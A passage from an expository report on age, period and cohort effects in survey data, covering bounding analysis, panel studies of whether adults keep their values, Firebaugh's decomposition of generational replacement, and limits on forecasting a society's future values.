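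A researcher can look for such missing causes by checking whether cohorts still show curves or jumps after accounting for education. A steady decline in religious upbringing would leave no curve, so this check would miss it. Fosse and Winship ran into this problem when they used years of education to explain cohort differences on the vocabulary test. They estimated a cohort slope of 0.888 but thought it was probably too high, because later cohorts also read fewer newspapers and watched more television.

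### Looking for cohorts that depart from the pattern

Luo and Hodges avoid the solution line by defining a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period. Researchers using their method first estimate the average age and period patterns, then test whether the cells of the table depart from these patterns by more than chance would explain. If they do, the researchers test the cells on each cohort's diagonal to find which cohorts are unusual. For those cohorts, the average departure shows how far they stand from the rest, and the trend in the departures shows whether the difference grows, lasts or fades as the cohort ages.

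In the court case example, agreement rose by 10 points only among people born in 1980. If the change lasts, the method puts this cohort 6 points above the pattern in both 2010 and 2020. The estimate is below 10 because the cohort's higher agreement also raises the averages for its ages and years. If the change fades, the cohort is 5.3 points above the pattern in 2010 and 0.7 in 2020. Luo and Hodges would advise caution about the trend because this cohort was surveyed only twice.

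Researchers applied the method to the employment of black and white women in the United States between 1990 and 2017. It is useful for finding out whether one generation is unusual. Because it leaves out steady differences between generations, it cannot show how much of an age gap will last.

### Bounding analysis

In a *bounding analysis*, the researcher states an assumption about the direction, size or shape of an effect, removes the parts of the solution line that contradict it, and reports the remaining range instead of a single estimate. Fosse and Winship, who developed the approach for age, period and cohort, recommend starting with what the data determine (the two sums and the curves) and then adding assumptions. After each step, the researcher should ask whether a narrower range would be worth a stronger assumption.

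In the invented country, the age and period slopes add up to 2. Suppose a researcher assumes that neither ageing nor period effects lower agreement, so neither slope can be negative. The age slope must then lie between 0 and 2, because a higher value would make the period slope negative. The cohort slope is always 4 points above the age slope, so it must lie between 4 and 6.

Another researcher thinks that people do not become more accepting with age and that later cohorts are no less accepting than earlier ones. The first belief means the age slope is at most 0, so the cohort slope is at most 4. The second means the cohort slope is at least 0. A third researcher has no view on direction but doubts that ageing changes agreement by more than 1 point per decade either way. The table shows the slopes still possible in each case, in points per decade.

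| Assumption | Age | Period | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ageing nor the times lower agreement | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 4 to 6 |
| Ageing does not raise agreement, and later cohorts are not less accepting | −4 to 0 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 4 |
| Ageing changes agreement by at most 1 point per decade | −1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 5 |

The 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds of 2020 were 16 points apart, and each assumption gives a different range for the lasting difference between their generations. Under the first, it is 16 to 24 points, so the young will keep their whole lead and may widen it. Under the second, it is 0 to 16, so they may lose all of it. Under the third, it is 12 to 20. The first two ranges overlap only at 16, where age has no effect, so choosing between them means deciding whether people become more or less accepting as they age.

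Assumptions can also contradict the data. Suppose a researcher assumes that ageing does not lower agreement and that cohorts differ by at most 3 points per decade. If no combination of age, period and cohort effects that fits the data satisfies both assumptions, at least one of them must be wrong, provided that the three effects add together. A single estimate from the intrinsic estimator or a multilevel model does not reveal such a conflict.

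Assumptions about shape can be much stronger than they sound. In the table with the television series, suppose a researcher assumes that the times never turned against divorce between 2000 and 2020. The 5-point bump disappeared after 2010, so a rising period trend must have made up for the loss. The period slope must then be at least 5, which leaves a cohort slope of 1 or less. The researcher would conclude that generations hardly differ, but that conclusion would depend on the temporary effect of one television series. For some data sets, Fosse and Winship suggest smoothing the observed effects first, so that sharp irregularities do not drive the result.

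Fosse and Winship's worked example uses the vocabulary test, which 23,824 white American-born men aged 30 or over had taken in the General Social Survey. The age and period slopes added up to −0.122 and the period and cohort slopes to 0.384. They first assumed that ageing does not reduce vocabulary overall, because the test measures accumulated knowledge rather than quick thinking. This implies a cohort slope of at least 0.506 and a negative period slope. They then took the 0.888 from the education model as an upper limit on the cohort slope, reasoning that television and the decline in reading had worked against education. These assumptions put the cohort slope between about 0.5 and 0.9, the age slope between 0 and 0.4, and the period slope between −0.5 and −0.1. Fosse and Winship conclude that differences between cohorts dominate the change in vocabulary.

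The sum of the age and period slopes was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the conclusion that period effects reduced vocabulary is uncertain. The upper limit on the cohort slope depends on the argument about television and reading, but dropping that argument would only allow larger slopes. A reader who disagrees can still see which assumption to change and work out what follows. The intrinsic estimator, by contrast, found that later cohorts knew more words, fewer words or about the same number, depending on the coding.

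Rohrer's *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* recommends bounding analysis to psychologists because its assumptions are easy to see. She demonstrates it on attitudes towards working mothers in the German General Social Survey, a repeated cross-section. An earlier version, *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects with Bounding Analyses*, used another question from the same survey, on whether the future looks so bad that having children is barely responsible. Assumptions about ageing are harder to defend for questions like these than for vocabulary, because becoming a parent, for example, might make someone more or less sympathetic to working mothers.

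Roemer and colleagues used weaker assumptions of this kind on their two million personality scores. They assumed that personality changes in a certain direction with age, rather than setting an effect to zero. They found that later cohorts were less extraverted, open and neurotic than earlier ones, and more agreeable. Over the same two decades, period effects appeared to make people more extraverted, open and conscientious. The cohort and period trends for extraversion and openness therefore ran in opposite directions, and a study that left out the survey year would have mixed them together. Roemer and colleagues conclude that period effects may explain several differences that psychologists had attributed to generations.

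Their conclusion is only as reliable as their assumption about ageing. Past studies of personality found fairly consistent age patterns, which makes it easier to defend a direction for the ageing effect, though those studies also had to make assumptions about periods and cohorts. Researchers who study moral and political values have less evidence to rely on. If they cannot say in which direction ageing moves opinions about divorce, the first two ranges for the invented country both remain possible, and the cohort slope could be anything from 0 to 6.

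## Do adults keep the values they formed when young?

How much of an age gap lasts depends on whether adults change their minds permanently. Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly, so they show whether a person's answer changes and whether the change lasts. Researchers usually compare two simple models of what happens between interviews.

In the *settled dispositions* model, people form a view early and keep it. A news story, a bad mood or a misread question may push one answer above or below this personal baseline, but it doesn't affect the next answer. In the *active updating* model, each answer starts from the previous one instead of a fixed baseline, and whatever the person has learned or lived through since then has a lasting effect. Mannheim and Ryder's explanation of social change requires most adults to be settled, while theories in which friends or party leaders change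 people's opinions require updating.

### Three answers from one person

Suppose a woman rates the acceptability of divorce at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and at 8 two years later. If she is actively updating her views, the best guess for her next answer is 8, because that answer already reflects whatever remains of her old view. If her views are settled, both answers are equally good measures of a fixed baseline, and the best guess is their average, 6. Researchers need at least three interviews to distinguish a lasting change of view from a temporary fluctuation.

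When a survey asks the same people a yes-or-no question three times, those whose first two answers differ can help show whether people are settled or changing their minds. If everyone is settled, the same answers are equally likely in any order, so "yes, no, no" is as common as "no, yes, no". Half of the people whose first two answers differ will therefore repeat their second answer, and half will go back to their first. If they have all changed their minds for good, they will all repeat their second answer, apart from mistakes and new changes.

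In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examine answers to a US General Social Survey question on whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If nobody had really changed, about 129 of them should have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, changed lastingly. That estimate is a little low, because 37 people who changed lastingly plus half of the other 220 would make 147. Even so, 37 people are less than 2 per cent of the sample.

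To apply the same idea to questions with any number of possible answers, they estimate this equation:

third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The weight φ (phi) is 0.5 if the two earlier answers predict the third equally well, as they should if people are settled. It moves towards 1 if the second answer is the better guide. β (beta) shows how well the earlier answers predict the third, and is needed because people who answer at random also have a φ of 0.5. People count as settled if changes in their answers don't last, even if they hold no firm opinion. Answers to the survey's questions about racial stereotypes, for example, had almost no consistency from one interview to the next. One study in Kiley's (2021) dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, covers 544 questions from ten panel data sets. The dissertation concludes that attitudes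 are stable on average over the long term but often waver a lot in the short term.

### The General Social Survey panels

Between 2006 and 2014 the General Social Survey included three overlapping panels, each with three interviews over four years. Kiley and Vaisey analysed 183 of the panels' questions about beliefs, attitudes and habits. For each question, they compared an equation that fixed φ at 0.5 with one that estimated φ from the data. They made the comparison with the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how closely an equation fits the data and adds a penalty for additional parameters.

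The fixed version was the better model for 75 questions, about 40 per cent, including many on abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. The other 108 showed some lasting change, but usually not much, and most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. Using the same method as for the abortion question, Kiley and Vaisey found that on most questions less than 1 per cent of people made a lasting change, and on no question did more than 5 per cent. The correction above would roughly double these figures, but they would still be small.

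Lasting change was more common where something outside the person keeps the change in place. People who start going to church or meeting friends in a bar make acquaintances who expect them back, and a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. Changes of political party also tended to last, more so than changes in how liberal or conservative people called themselves. Changes of opinion on gay rights tended to last too, at a time when political leaders were revising their own positions. Support for legalising marijuana also grew nationally, but few individuals changed their views lastingly, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute most of the growth to cohort replacement.

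Some of the apparent updating reflects a change in circumstances rather than in values. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of all, because Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush during the study and people were then judging a different government. φ was 0.95 in the panel that began just before the change of president, and 0.57 in the panel that took place entirely under Obama.

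If cohorts acquire their values in youth, young adults should update more than older ones. Kiley and Vaisey found a consistent age difference for only 22 of the 108 questions that showed any updating. On 14 of these, younger people updated more. For example, after the age of 30, people showed no sign of lasting change in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. On the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form a clear opinion on some matters until they have to face them.

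Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, checked these results with another method. They compared how closely all three answers resemble one another, rather than predicting only the third. If dispositions are settled, a person's first answer is as similar to the third as to the second, whereas under active updating, answers given closer together in time are more alike. They report more than 500 questions in their summary, but these are the same 183 questions analysed separately in each panel, which makes 536 data sets.

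The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of the data sets and the updating model in 16 per cent, while neither was clearly better in the rest. Of the 176 questions that appeared in all three panels, 69 favoured the settled model every time. Only three favoured the updating model every time, and all three are about behaviour: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. Another 58 favoured the settled model in at least one panel and the updating model in at least one other. Vaisey and Kiley attribute these mixed results partly to events that only some panels lived through, and partly to lasting changes so rare that a sample of this size detects them only sometimes. The second study uses the same interviews, so it shows that the result doesn't depend on the method but adds no new evidence about people.

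Neither comparison is designed to detect a change that moves everyone by the same amount, as a lasting period effect can. If all respondents become slightly more accepting of divorce, their relative positions stay the same, and the constant in Kiley and Vaisey's equation absorbs the shift. Vaisey and Kiley therefore also tested a model with no updating and no change in the average. It fitted 83 per cent of the data sets acceptably and 53 per cent well, so on most questions the averages can't have moved far in four years.

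However, a researcher could easily miss a slow drift in a four-year panel. In the invented country from the earlier sections, agreement that divorce is acceptable rises by 2 points per decade within each cohort, which is 0.8 points over four years and 8 points over forty. If as many people switched answers as on the abortion question, chance alone could move the net result over four years by about 1.4 points in either direction.

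### Longer panels and life events

*Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six longer-running panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Some of the series ran for 36 years. Lersch proposed a third model, in which each person has a starting level, as in the settled model, and a personal trend that can slope up or down. He found strong support for lasting change through adult life, though the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

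*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 2023) compares the models on 428 measures. Lersch's model did best on 297, the settled model on 112, and the updating model on none. On average, people changed by about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which is less than a fifth of a point on a 0-to-10 scale with a standard deviation of 2.5.

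Lersch attributes the changes to experiences such as taking on a new social role or moving to a new environment, but Edelmann and colleagues point out that he did not measure these experiences directly. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, tested whether six of them changed people's political views: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. He used four panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with 40 measures of views on issues such as immigration, redistribution and whether men should be the breadwinners. To remove influences that affected everyone, he compared how people's views changed after an event with how other people's views changed over the same period. None of the events had a substantive effect, regardless of people's age at the time or their interest in politics.

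This weakens Lersch's explanation, but not his finding that people change. People's political views may change for reasons unrelated to these six events, or the events may affect values outside politics. Other research finds lasting effects of experience. Edelmann and colleagues cite an estimate that a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences shifts people's views on moral relativism, the idea that right and wrong depend on one's standpoint. The difference from people without a college degree was about 0.2 standard deviations, the largest effect in that study.

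### How much of the difference comes from change

Edelmann, Kiley and their co-authors think the disagreement with Lersch comes mostly from the method. Both sides sorted questions by which model fitted best. This puts questions on which people barely change in the same category as those on which they change a great deal, and a larger sample or a longer panel moves more questions into the "change" category. Edelmann, Kiley and their co-authors propose measuring how much of the variation in answers comes from lasting change.

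Suppose Anna and Ben rate the acceptability of divorce three times:

| | First interview | Second interview | Third interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The overall average is 5. Statisticians measure variation by squaring each answer's distance from the average and adding up the squares, which gives 32 here. The stable difference between Anna, who averages 3, and Ben, who averages 7, accounts for 24 of this. Anna's steady rise accounts for another 2, and Ben's temporary jump to 9 accounts for the remaining 6. The measure ω (omega) leaves out temporary changes like Ben's and gives lasting change as a share of the rest, which is 2 out of 26, or about 8 per cent.

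Edelmann and colleagues calculated ω for 609 questions from seven panel surveys in five countries, including those that Lersch and Kiley and Vaisey had used. The median was 9.4 per cent and the highest value was 26 per cent. Questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties were near the bottom. Questions about life satisfaction, personal finances or confidence in particular leaders, where the circumstances change, were near the top. Temporary fluctuations usually accounted for 22 to 37 per cent of all variation, several times the share due to lasting change.

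Unlike a comparison between models, the measure can rank the questions on which people do change. Kiley and Vaisey found updating in Americans' confidence in both the press and religious leaders, but ω is 16 per cent for the press and 5 per cent for religious leaders. The measure can also compare groups. On more than 80 per cent of the General Social Survey questions, lasting change made up a smaller share for college graduates than for everyone else. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may settle people's views, though they warn that graduates differ from other people in age, class and much else.

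The two sides now agree that lasting change is common but small. A society's average can move even when ω is low. If Ben had answered 6, 7 and 8, both people would have moved by 2 points and the average would have risen from 4 to 6. The stable difference would still contribute 24 and the change only 4, so ω would be 14 per cent. ω is a measure of why people differ from one another, which is what these sociologists disputed. Finding out how far a population's average has moved requires the averages too.

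### What panels cannot show

A panel starts partway through people's lives, so the settled part of an answer reflects everything that happened before the first interview, not only childhood. A man who left the church at 40 and joins a panel at 60 will look settled, as Edelmann and colleagues acknowledge. The panels therefore support the claim that adults mostly keep the views they already have, for as long as researchers follow them. They provide much weaker evidence that these views date from youth.

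The youngest people in the General Social Survey are 18, so its panels also miss the years in which, according to Mannheim and Inglehart, basic values form. Kiley and Vaisey think opinions on many of the questions that showed no updating had settled before that age, and they call for more surveys of children and adolescents. Until researchers have such data, they must infer that values form early from their stability in adulthood.

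Small changes can also accumulate. If a different 37 of 2,259 people change their minds for good every two years, about a third of the population will have changed within forty years. Edelmann and colleagues found evidence of this. When they dropped each person's last interview, ω fell for most questions, so people show more lasting change when researchers follow them for longer.

Some real changes look like noise. Edelmann and colleagues assume that lasting change follows a straight line, so their measure counts a person who abandons a view and returns to it ten years later as fluctuating. With Kiley and Vaisey's method, it is hard to distinguish people who change their minds between every pair of interviews from settled people who answer carelessly. Careless answers in general push φ towards 0.5.

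The interviews themselves may also affect the answers. Being asked about a subject may prompt people to form an opinion, which would produce extra updating, or to repeat an earlier answer to be consistent, which would hide real updating. Kiley and Vaisey doubt that many respondents were trying to be consistent, because the answers varied too much.

A panel also cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of the times, whether views change or stay the same. If the average opinion of divorce among people born in 1970 never changed, ageing could still be making them less accepting while the times made them more so. Their views would then hold steady only as long as the two effects cancelled out.

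## How much value change comes from generations replacing one another?

If most adults keep most of their views, as the panels suggest, a society's average views should change mainly because some people die and others come of age. Researchers can check this with repeated cross-sections. In 1989 the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh proposed a *linear decomposition*, which divides the change in an average into change within cohorts and change from cohort replacement.

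### Dividing a rise in two

In the divorce example, agreement rose from 32 per cent of adults in 2000 to 44 per cent in 2020. To divide those 12 points, a researcher first fits an equation to the answers from all the surveys:

Y = constant + b₁ × survey year + b₂ × birth year

The slope b₁ compares people born in the same year but interviewed at different times. Here it is 2 points per decade, which is the rise along a diagonal of the table. The slope b₂ compares people in the same survey who were born at different times. It is 4 points per decade, which is the gap between one age group and the next. The software can estimate both slopes because the equation leaves out age.

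The researcher then multiplies each slope by the change in its variable's average. The survey year rose by 20 years, from 2000 to 2020. The average birth year of the people surveyed also rose by 20 years, from 1950 to 1970.

| Variable | Slope (points per decade) | Change in the mean | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey year | 2 | 2 decades | 4 points within cohorts |
| Birth year | 4 | 2 decades | 8 points from replacement |

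We can get the same 8 points without a regression by imagining that nobody died or came of age after 2000. Each of the five cohorts would have gained 4 points by 2020, assuming the two oldest followed the trend at ages 80 and 90, which the surveys don't cover. The average would then have been 36 per cent instead of 44.

Replacement changes an ageing society more slowly because the mean birth year rises more slowly. Suppose that families have fewer children and people live longer, so that in 2020 the groups aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 make up 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent of adults. The mean birth year is then 1965 instead of 1970, replacement contributes 6 points instead of 8, and the average reaches only 42 per cent.

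Fosse analysed Americans' trust in other people using the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2018. On the scale of his statistical model, the slope was −0.192 for survey year and −0.485 for birth year. If the age structure had stayed the same, generational replacement would account for 0.485 of a total fall of 0.677, or 72 per cent. A single survey would have wrongly suggested that people become more trusting with age, because older Americans trusted others more than younger ones did. Cohorts actually became slightly less trusting as they aged.

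### What the division cannot show

Neither of Firebaugh's slopes is a pure effect. Fosse shows that b₁ is the age slope plus the period slope, and that b₂ is the cohort slope minus the age slope. All three accounts of the divorce table therefore give the same result (in points per decade):

| Account | Age | Period | Cohort | b₁ (age + period) | b₂ (cohort − age) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No age effect | 0 | +2 | +4 | 2 | 4 |
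| No cohort effect | −4 | +6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No period effect | +2 | 0 | +6 | 2 | 4 |

Replacement contributes 8 points even in a country where generations do not differ at all. In that country, changing times raise everyone's agreement by 12 points over twenty years, but ageing lowers it by 8, so people who live through the whole period gain only 4. Deaths remove people at the age when agreement is lowest, and newcomers join at the age when it is highest. This keeps the population from getting older on average, which offsets the 8 points lost to ageing.

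If there were no further period effects after 2020, the average would change differently in each case. With no age effect, it would keep rising by 4 points per decade as new cohorts arrived. With no cohort effect, it would stay at 44 per cent however many old people died. If there had never been a period effect, it would keep rising by 6 points per decade. A replacement share of two thirds is compatible with all three cases.

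Firebaugh described his method as "meant to be descriptive, not causal". The sociologist Norval Glenn left it out of a 2005 textbook on cohort analysis because he no longer thought it very helpful for understanding change, and he argued that it is meaningful only where age has no effect. That condition seems too strict. Whatever effect ageing has, the 8 points correctly measure how much lower agreement would be if the population of 2000 had lived on without being replaced, though they don't measure how much a new generation's values changed the country.

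Fosse adds that Firebaugh's equation fits straight lines, so it discards any curves and jumps. It also counts shifts caused by changes in a cohort's membership as within-cohort change, even when nobody has changed their mind. People with different views may die at different ages, or immigrants may join the cohort.

### Half a century of American answers

James A. Davis, who founded the General Social Survey, called the differences between cohorts the social "climate" and the changes within them the "weather". In *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, he tracked answers to 42 questions from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. Opinion as a whole became more liberal, but within cohorts it moved in a conservative direction during the 1970s.

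Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, extended this work to 283 measures. He used every suitable question that the survey had asked at least four times over at least twenty years, up to 2018. Most measure attitudes, and 58 measure behaviour, status or identity, such as marriage and newspaper reading. For each measure, he estimated a separate effect for each of the 32 surveys and each of 32 groups of birth years, so he didn't have to assume that trends were straight lines. He then calculated how much birth year explained beyond survey year, and how much survey year explained beyond birth year, as correlations between 0 and 1.

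All 283 measures changed by a statistically significant amount between cohorts, within cohorts or both. Many of these changes were small, but in samples of up to 64,426 people even small changes are significant. For the median measure, survey year and birth year together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation between people. Views on abortion, which divide American politics, ranked 237th in amount of change, and identification with organised religion, which declined, ranked 63rd.

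The cohort component was larger than the period component for 195 of the 283 measures (69 per cent), and for 23 of the 25 that changed most. Cohort and period changes were mostly in the same direction. Hout compared the earliest and latest cohorts, and the earliest and latest surveys. Each change was classified as liberal or conservative according to which group tends to give the answer that became more common. On attitudes, the latest cohorts were more liberal than the earliest on 62 per cent of the measures and more conservative on 5 per cent. Within cohorts, 51 per cent of the measures moved in a liberal direction and 11 per cent in a conservative one.

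The table shows how differently individual questions behaved.

| Question | Period component | Cohort component |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties for an atheist | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Whether sex before marriage is wrong | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Whether men should be the breadwinners | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Legalising marijuana | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Same-sex marriage | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Confidence in the press | 0.22 | 0.04 |

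Attitudes to sex before marriage changed almost entirely through generations replacing one another. In the early 1970s, 62 per cent of Americans born before 1915 thought it always wrong, while 51 per cent of those born in 1954 thought it not wrong at all. Each cohort's views then barely changed for the rest of its members' lives. But people born after 1954 were no more accepting than those born that year, so the rise in acceptance had to slow as the older cohorts died out. The same happened with the belief that men should be the breadwinners. Each cohort up to the one born in 1966 rejected it more than the last, and later cohorts all held much the same view.

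Support for legalising marijuana rose from 17 per cent in 1987 to 67 per cent in 2018. Hout found that, in any given year, people born after the 1950s differed little from those born in 1954, and that support fell in all cohorts through the 1980s before rising again. Replacement could therefore have contributed to the growth only as people born before the baby boom died, and it cannot explain the fall. These findings cast doubt on Kiley and Vaisey's conclusion, drawn from panels that lasted only four years, that replacement accounts for most of the growth.

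Older adults took part in such shifts too. In *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) used 25 rounds of the same survey to test the stereotype that people's opinions become rigid or conservative with age. According to Hout, the changes they found within cohorts at midlife and beyond contradict it.

Hout's figure of 69 per cent comes from correlations that measure how well birth year and survey year distinguish between respondents. They do not measure how far the average moved, so the figure is not the share of change that replacement caused. For the divorce table, his method would give a cohort component about four times as large as the period component, although replacement contributed only twice as many points as within-cohort change. Birth year accounts for more of the variation because the people in each survey were born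 up to forty years apart, while the surveys span only twenty years.

Hout also left age out of his model. He reasoned that age effects would show up as interactions between survey year and birth year, and found significant interactions for only 25 measures, including retirement, marriage and evenings spent in a bar. That test can detect nonlinear age effects, such as a steep rise in retirement after sixty, but not a steady age effect, because the model divides it between survey year and birth year. If people became a little more conservative with each year of life, Hout's estimate of the period effect would be less liberal than the true effect, and his estimate of the cohort effect would be more liberal.

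### Postmaterialist values in Western Europe

Inglehart's idea that a prosperous childhood produces lasting priorities has been the standard argument for cohort replacement since the 1970s. The surveys behind it ask people to choose their country's two most important goals from a list of four: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. Inglehart called those who choose order and prices *materialists*, those who choose more say and free speech *postmaterialists*, and everyone else mixed. Researchers usually report the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists, an index that runs from −100 to 100.

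Abramson and Inglehart (1992), in *Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies*, examined surveys from 1970 to 1990. Much as in the check on the divorce table, they calculated what the index would have been if the original population had never lost or gained a cohort, and compared this with the real index. Replacement was the main force behind the growth of postmaterialism in France, Italy and Ireland, and contributed to it in West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark. In Belgium, where values hardly changed, it may have prevented a move towards materialism. According to *The Evidence for Generational Replacement*, the five-volume study *Beliefs in Government* also found that values in Western Europe had shifted, and singled out replacement as an important way such changes reach politics.

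Critics objected that the index follows the economy. "Fighting rising prices" is one of the four answers, so people may choose it when prices jump and drop it when inflation slows, without changing their deeper priorities. In Abramson and Inglehart's own figures, the correlation between inflation and materialism ranged from 0.63 in Britain to 0.87 in the Netherlands in seven of the eight countries. It was weak in Belgium, at 0.33. This fits Duch and Taylor's finding that scores followed the economy at the time of the interview.

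Inglehart accepted that inflation moved the index but thought its effect was temporary and that generational replacement drove the long-term trend. Tormos (2012), in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, disagreed after repeating the calculation for six countries with surveys up to 1999. He concluded that each generation had also become systematically more postmaterialist as Europe grew richer, and he took this as evidence of adult learning. In his data, younger cohorts always scored higher than older ones, and the gaps between them stayed fairly constant as all their scores changed.

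Some of the change was much too fast for generational replacement to explain. In Germany the index rose 41 points in six years, from −36.5 in 1981 to 4.3 in 1987, while most of the adult population was still the same people.

Tormos's scores for individual cohorts also show that the answer depends on the starting year. The last row of the table combines the scores of all cohorts, including those not shown, weighted by their share of the population.

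| Born | 1973 | 1981 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916–25 | −35 | −46 | −38 |
| 1926–35 | −31 | −42 | −31 |
| 1936–45 | −24 | −35 | −13 |
| 1946–54 | −8 | −27 | −12 |
| All adults | −29 | −35 | −12 |

Between 1973 and 1999 the index rose by about 16 points for all adults but by an average of only about 1 point within the four cohorts, so replacement accounts for nearly the whole rise, as Inglehart would have expected. Between 1981 and 1999 it rose by about 23 points for all adults and by an average of 14 within the same cohorts, so most of the change happened within cohorts, as Tormos argued. The results differ because Europe in 1981 was still in the economic crisis that had depressed every cohort's score. A researcher who starts in 1981 will therefore count the recovery as adult learning, while one who starts in 1973 will hardly see it.

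The longer comparison favours replacement, but it cannot show that the differences between generations are permanent, because the effects of ageing and rising prosperity may have offset each other within each cohort. The political scientist W. Phillips Shively made a similar objection in 1991, arguing that Inglehart had not definitively ruled out a life-cycle explanation.

Estimating a population's values as if nobody had died also requires a guess about people who are no longer in the surveys. Abramson and Inglehart did not use scores from after 1982 for people born between 1906 and 1915, because postmaterialists tend to have more education and income and to live longer, which can make an old cohort look more postmaterialist even if nobody in it has changed. For later years they kept this cohort at its average for 1981 and 1982, when scores were low. Holding a cohort still while the others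 rise makes replacement look more important. In the divorce example, keeping the two oldest cohorts at their last recorded figures would raise the contribution of replacement from 8 points to 9.2. Using the survivors' scores would have introduced the opposite error, making replacement look less important than it was.

Abramson and Inglehart also acknowledged that one of their earlier projections had underestimated the growth of postmaterialism, because all six cohorts they could follow between 1985 and 1990 had moved towards it. They wrote that they could estimate future replacement but not future period effects. They expected replacement to matter less over the following two decades, because low birth rates in the late 1970s and 1980s meant that fewer young people would reach adulthood.

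### Attitudes to same-sex relations

American views of same-sex relations changed across generations and within them. Hout found that Americans born in 1906 were half a standard deviation more disapproving than those born in 1954, who were in turn half a standard deviation more disapproving than those born in 1990. Within cohorts, disapproval grew during the 1970s and 1980s, then fell by about a full standard deviation, so that by 2018 the share who called sex between people of the same sex "not wrong at all" was 30 percentage points higher than in 1990.

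These figures allow a rough version of Firebaugh's calculation. One standard deviation spread over the 84 birth years from 1906 to 1990 is about 0.012 per year. The mean birth year of American adults could have risen by at most about 28 years between 1990 and 2018, and somewhat less because the population was ageing. Replacement therefore contributed at most about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly 10 percentage points, compared with 30 from change within cohorts. The three-to-one ratio is approximate because the gaps between cohorts weren't equally wide, but replacement clearly played the smaller part.

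A steady age effect cannot explain the change within cohorts, because people's views reversed direction even though they were getting older both before and after 1990. The times must have become much more favourable to same-sex relations after 1990. Survey data can identify such a turn in an additive model, and the turn fits the panel evidence that changes of opinion on gay rights tended to last.

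Opinion on same-sex marriage, which the survey first asked about in 1988, changed even more. It ranked fifth of the 283 measures in overall change. Its period and cohort components were equally large (see the table of American questions).

The survey also asks whether a gay man should be allowed to give a public speech, teach at a college and have his book in the public library. Support for these freedoms grew almost entirely through replacement, and Hout found no change within cohorts. Many older Americans came to accept same-sex relations and marriage, but they hardly changed their minds about these freedoms.

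## Can a society's future values be projected?

The three accounts of the divorce table explain the change in opinion differently but lead to the same forecast. If every trend continues and the five age groups remain equal in size, 56 per cent of adults in that country will find divorce acceptable in 2040, up from 44 per cent in 2020.

With equal age groups, the mix of ages is the same in both years, so ageing cannot change the average. But people in the 2040 survey were born, and answer, two decades later than people of the same age in 2020. If there is no age effect, the later date adds 4 points to the average and the later births add 8. The later date adds all 12 if there is no cohort effect, and the later births add all 12 if there is no period effect. The average rises each decade by the sum of the period and cohort slopes. The data determine that sum, so a forecaster doesn't need to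 know either slope separately.

Fosse and Winship, citing Theodore Holford, conclude that the identification problem does not affect forecasts that extend linear trends. Fannon and Nielsen (2018), in *Age-period cohort models*, give the example of an official planning for schools, who can fit a model to past counts of children at each age and extend it into the future without separating age, period and cohort effects.

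The three accounts still give the same average if the country ages, because they give the same figure for every cell of the future table. If the adults of 2040 have the same mix of ages as the ageing society in the last section, that average is 54 per cent.

### When the accounts disagree

The agreement ends if one trend stops and the others continue. For example, the period effect could stay at its 2020 level, or it could keep changing while the cohort effect stays the same for everyone born from 1990 onward. The table shows the average in 2040, in per cent.

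| Account | All trends continue | Period change stops in 2020 | Cohorts stop differing after 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No age effect | 56 | 52 | 53.6 |
| No cohort effect | 56 | 44 | 56 |
| No period effect | 56 | 56 | 52.4 |

If period change stops, the national average follows the three paths from the last section. Each path's figure for 2040 is also a forecast for the people who were 30 in 2020, 52 per cent of whom accepted divorce. They will be 50 in 2040, the middle of the five age groups, and because the table is so regular, the middle group's figure is also the national average.

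Someone who forecasts 52 per cent because "the young will keep their views" is therefore assuming the first account, though the surveys up to 2020 fit the other two equally well. An AI developer who wanted a projected target for 2040 could defend any figure from 44 to 56 per cent, a range as wide as the change between 2000 and 2020. Whether a developer should aim at a forecast at all is a separate, moral question.

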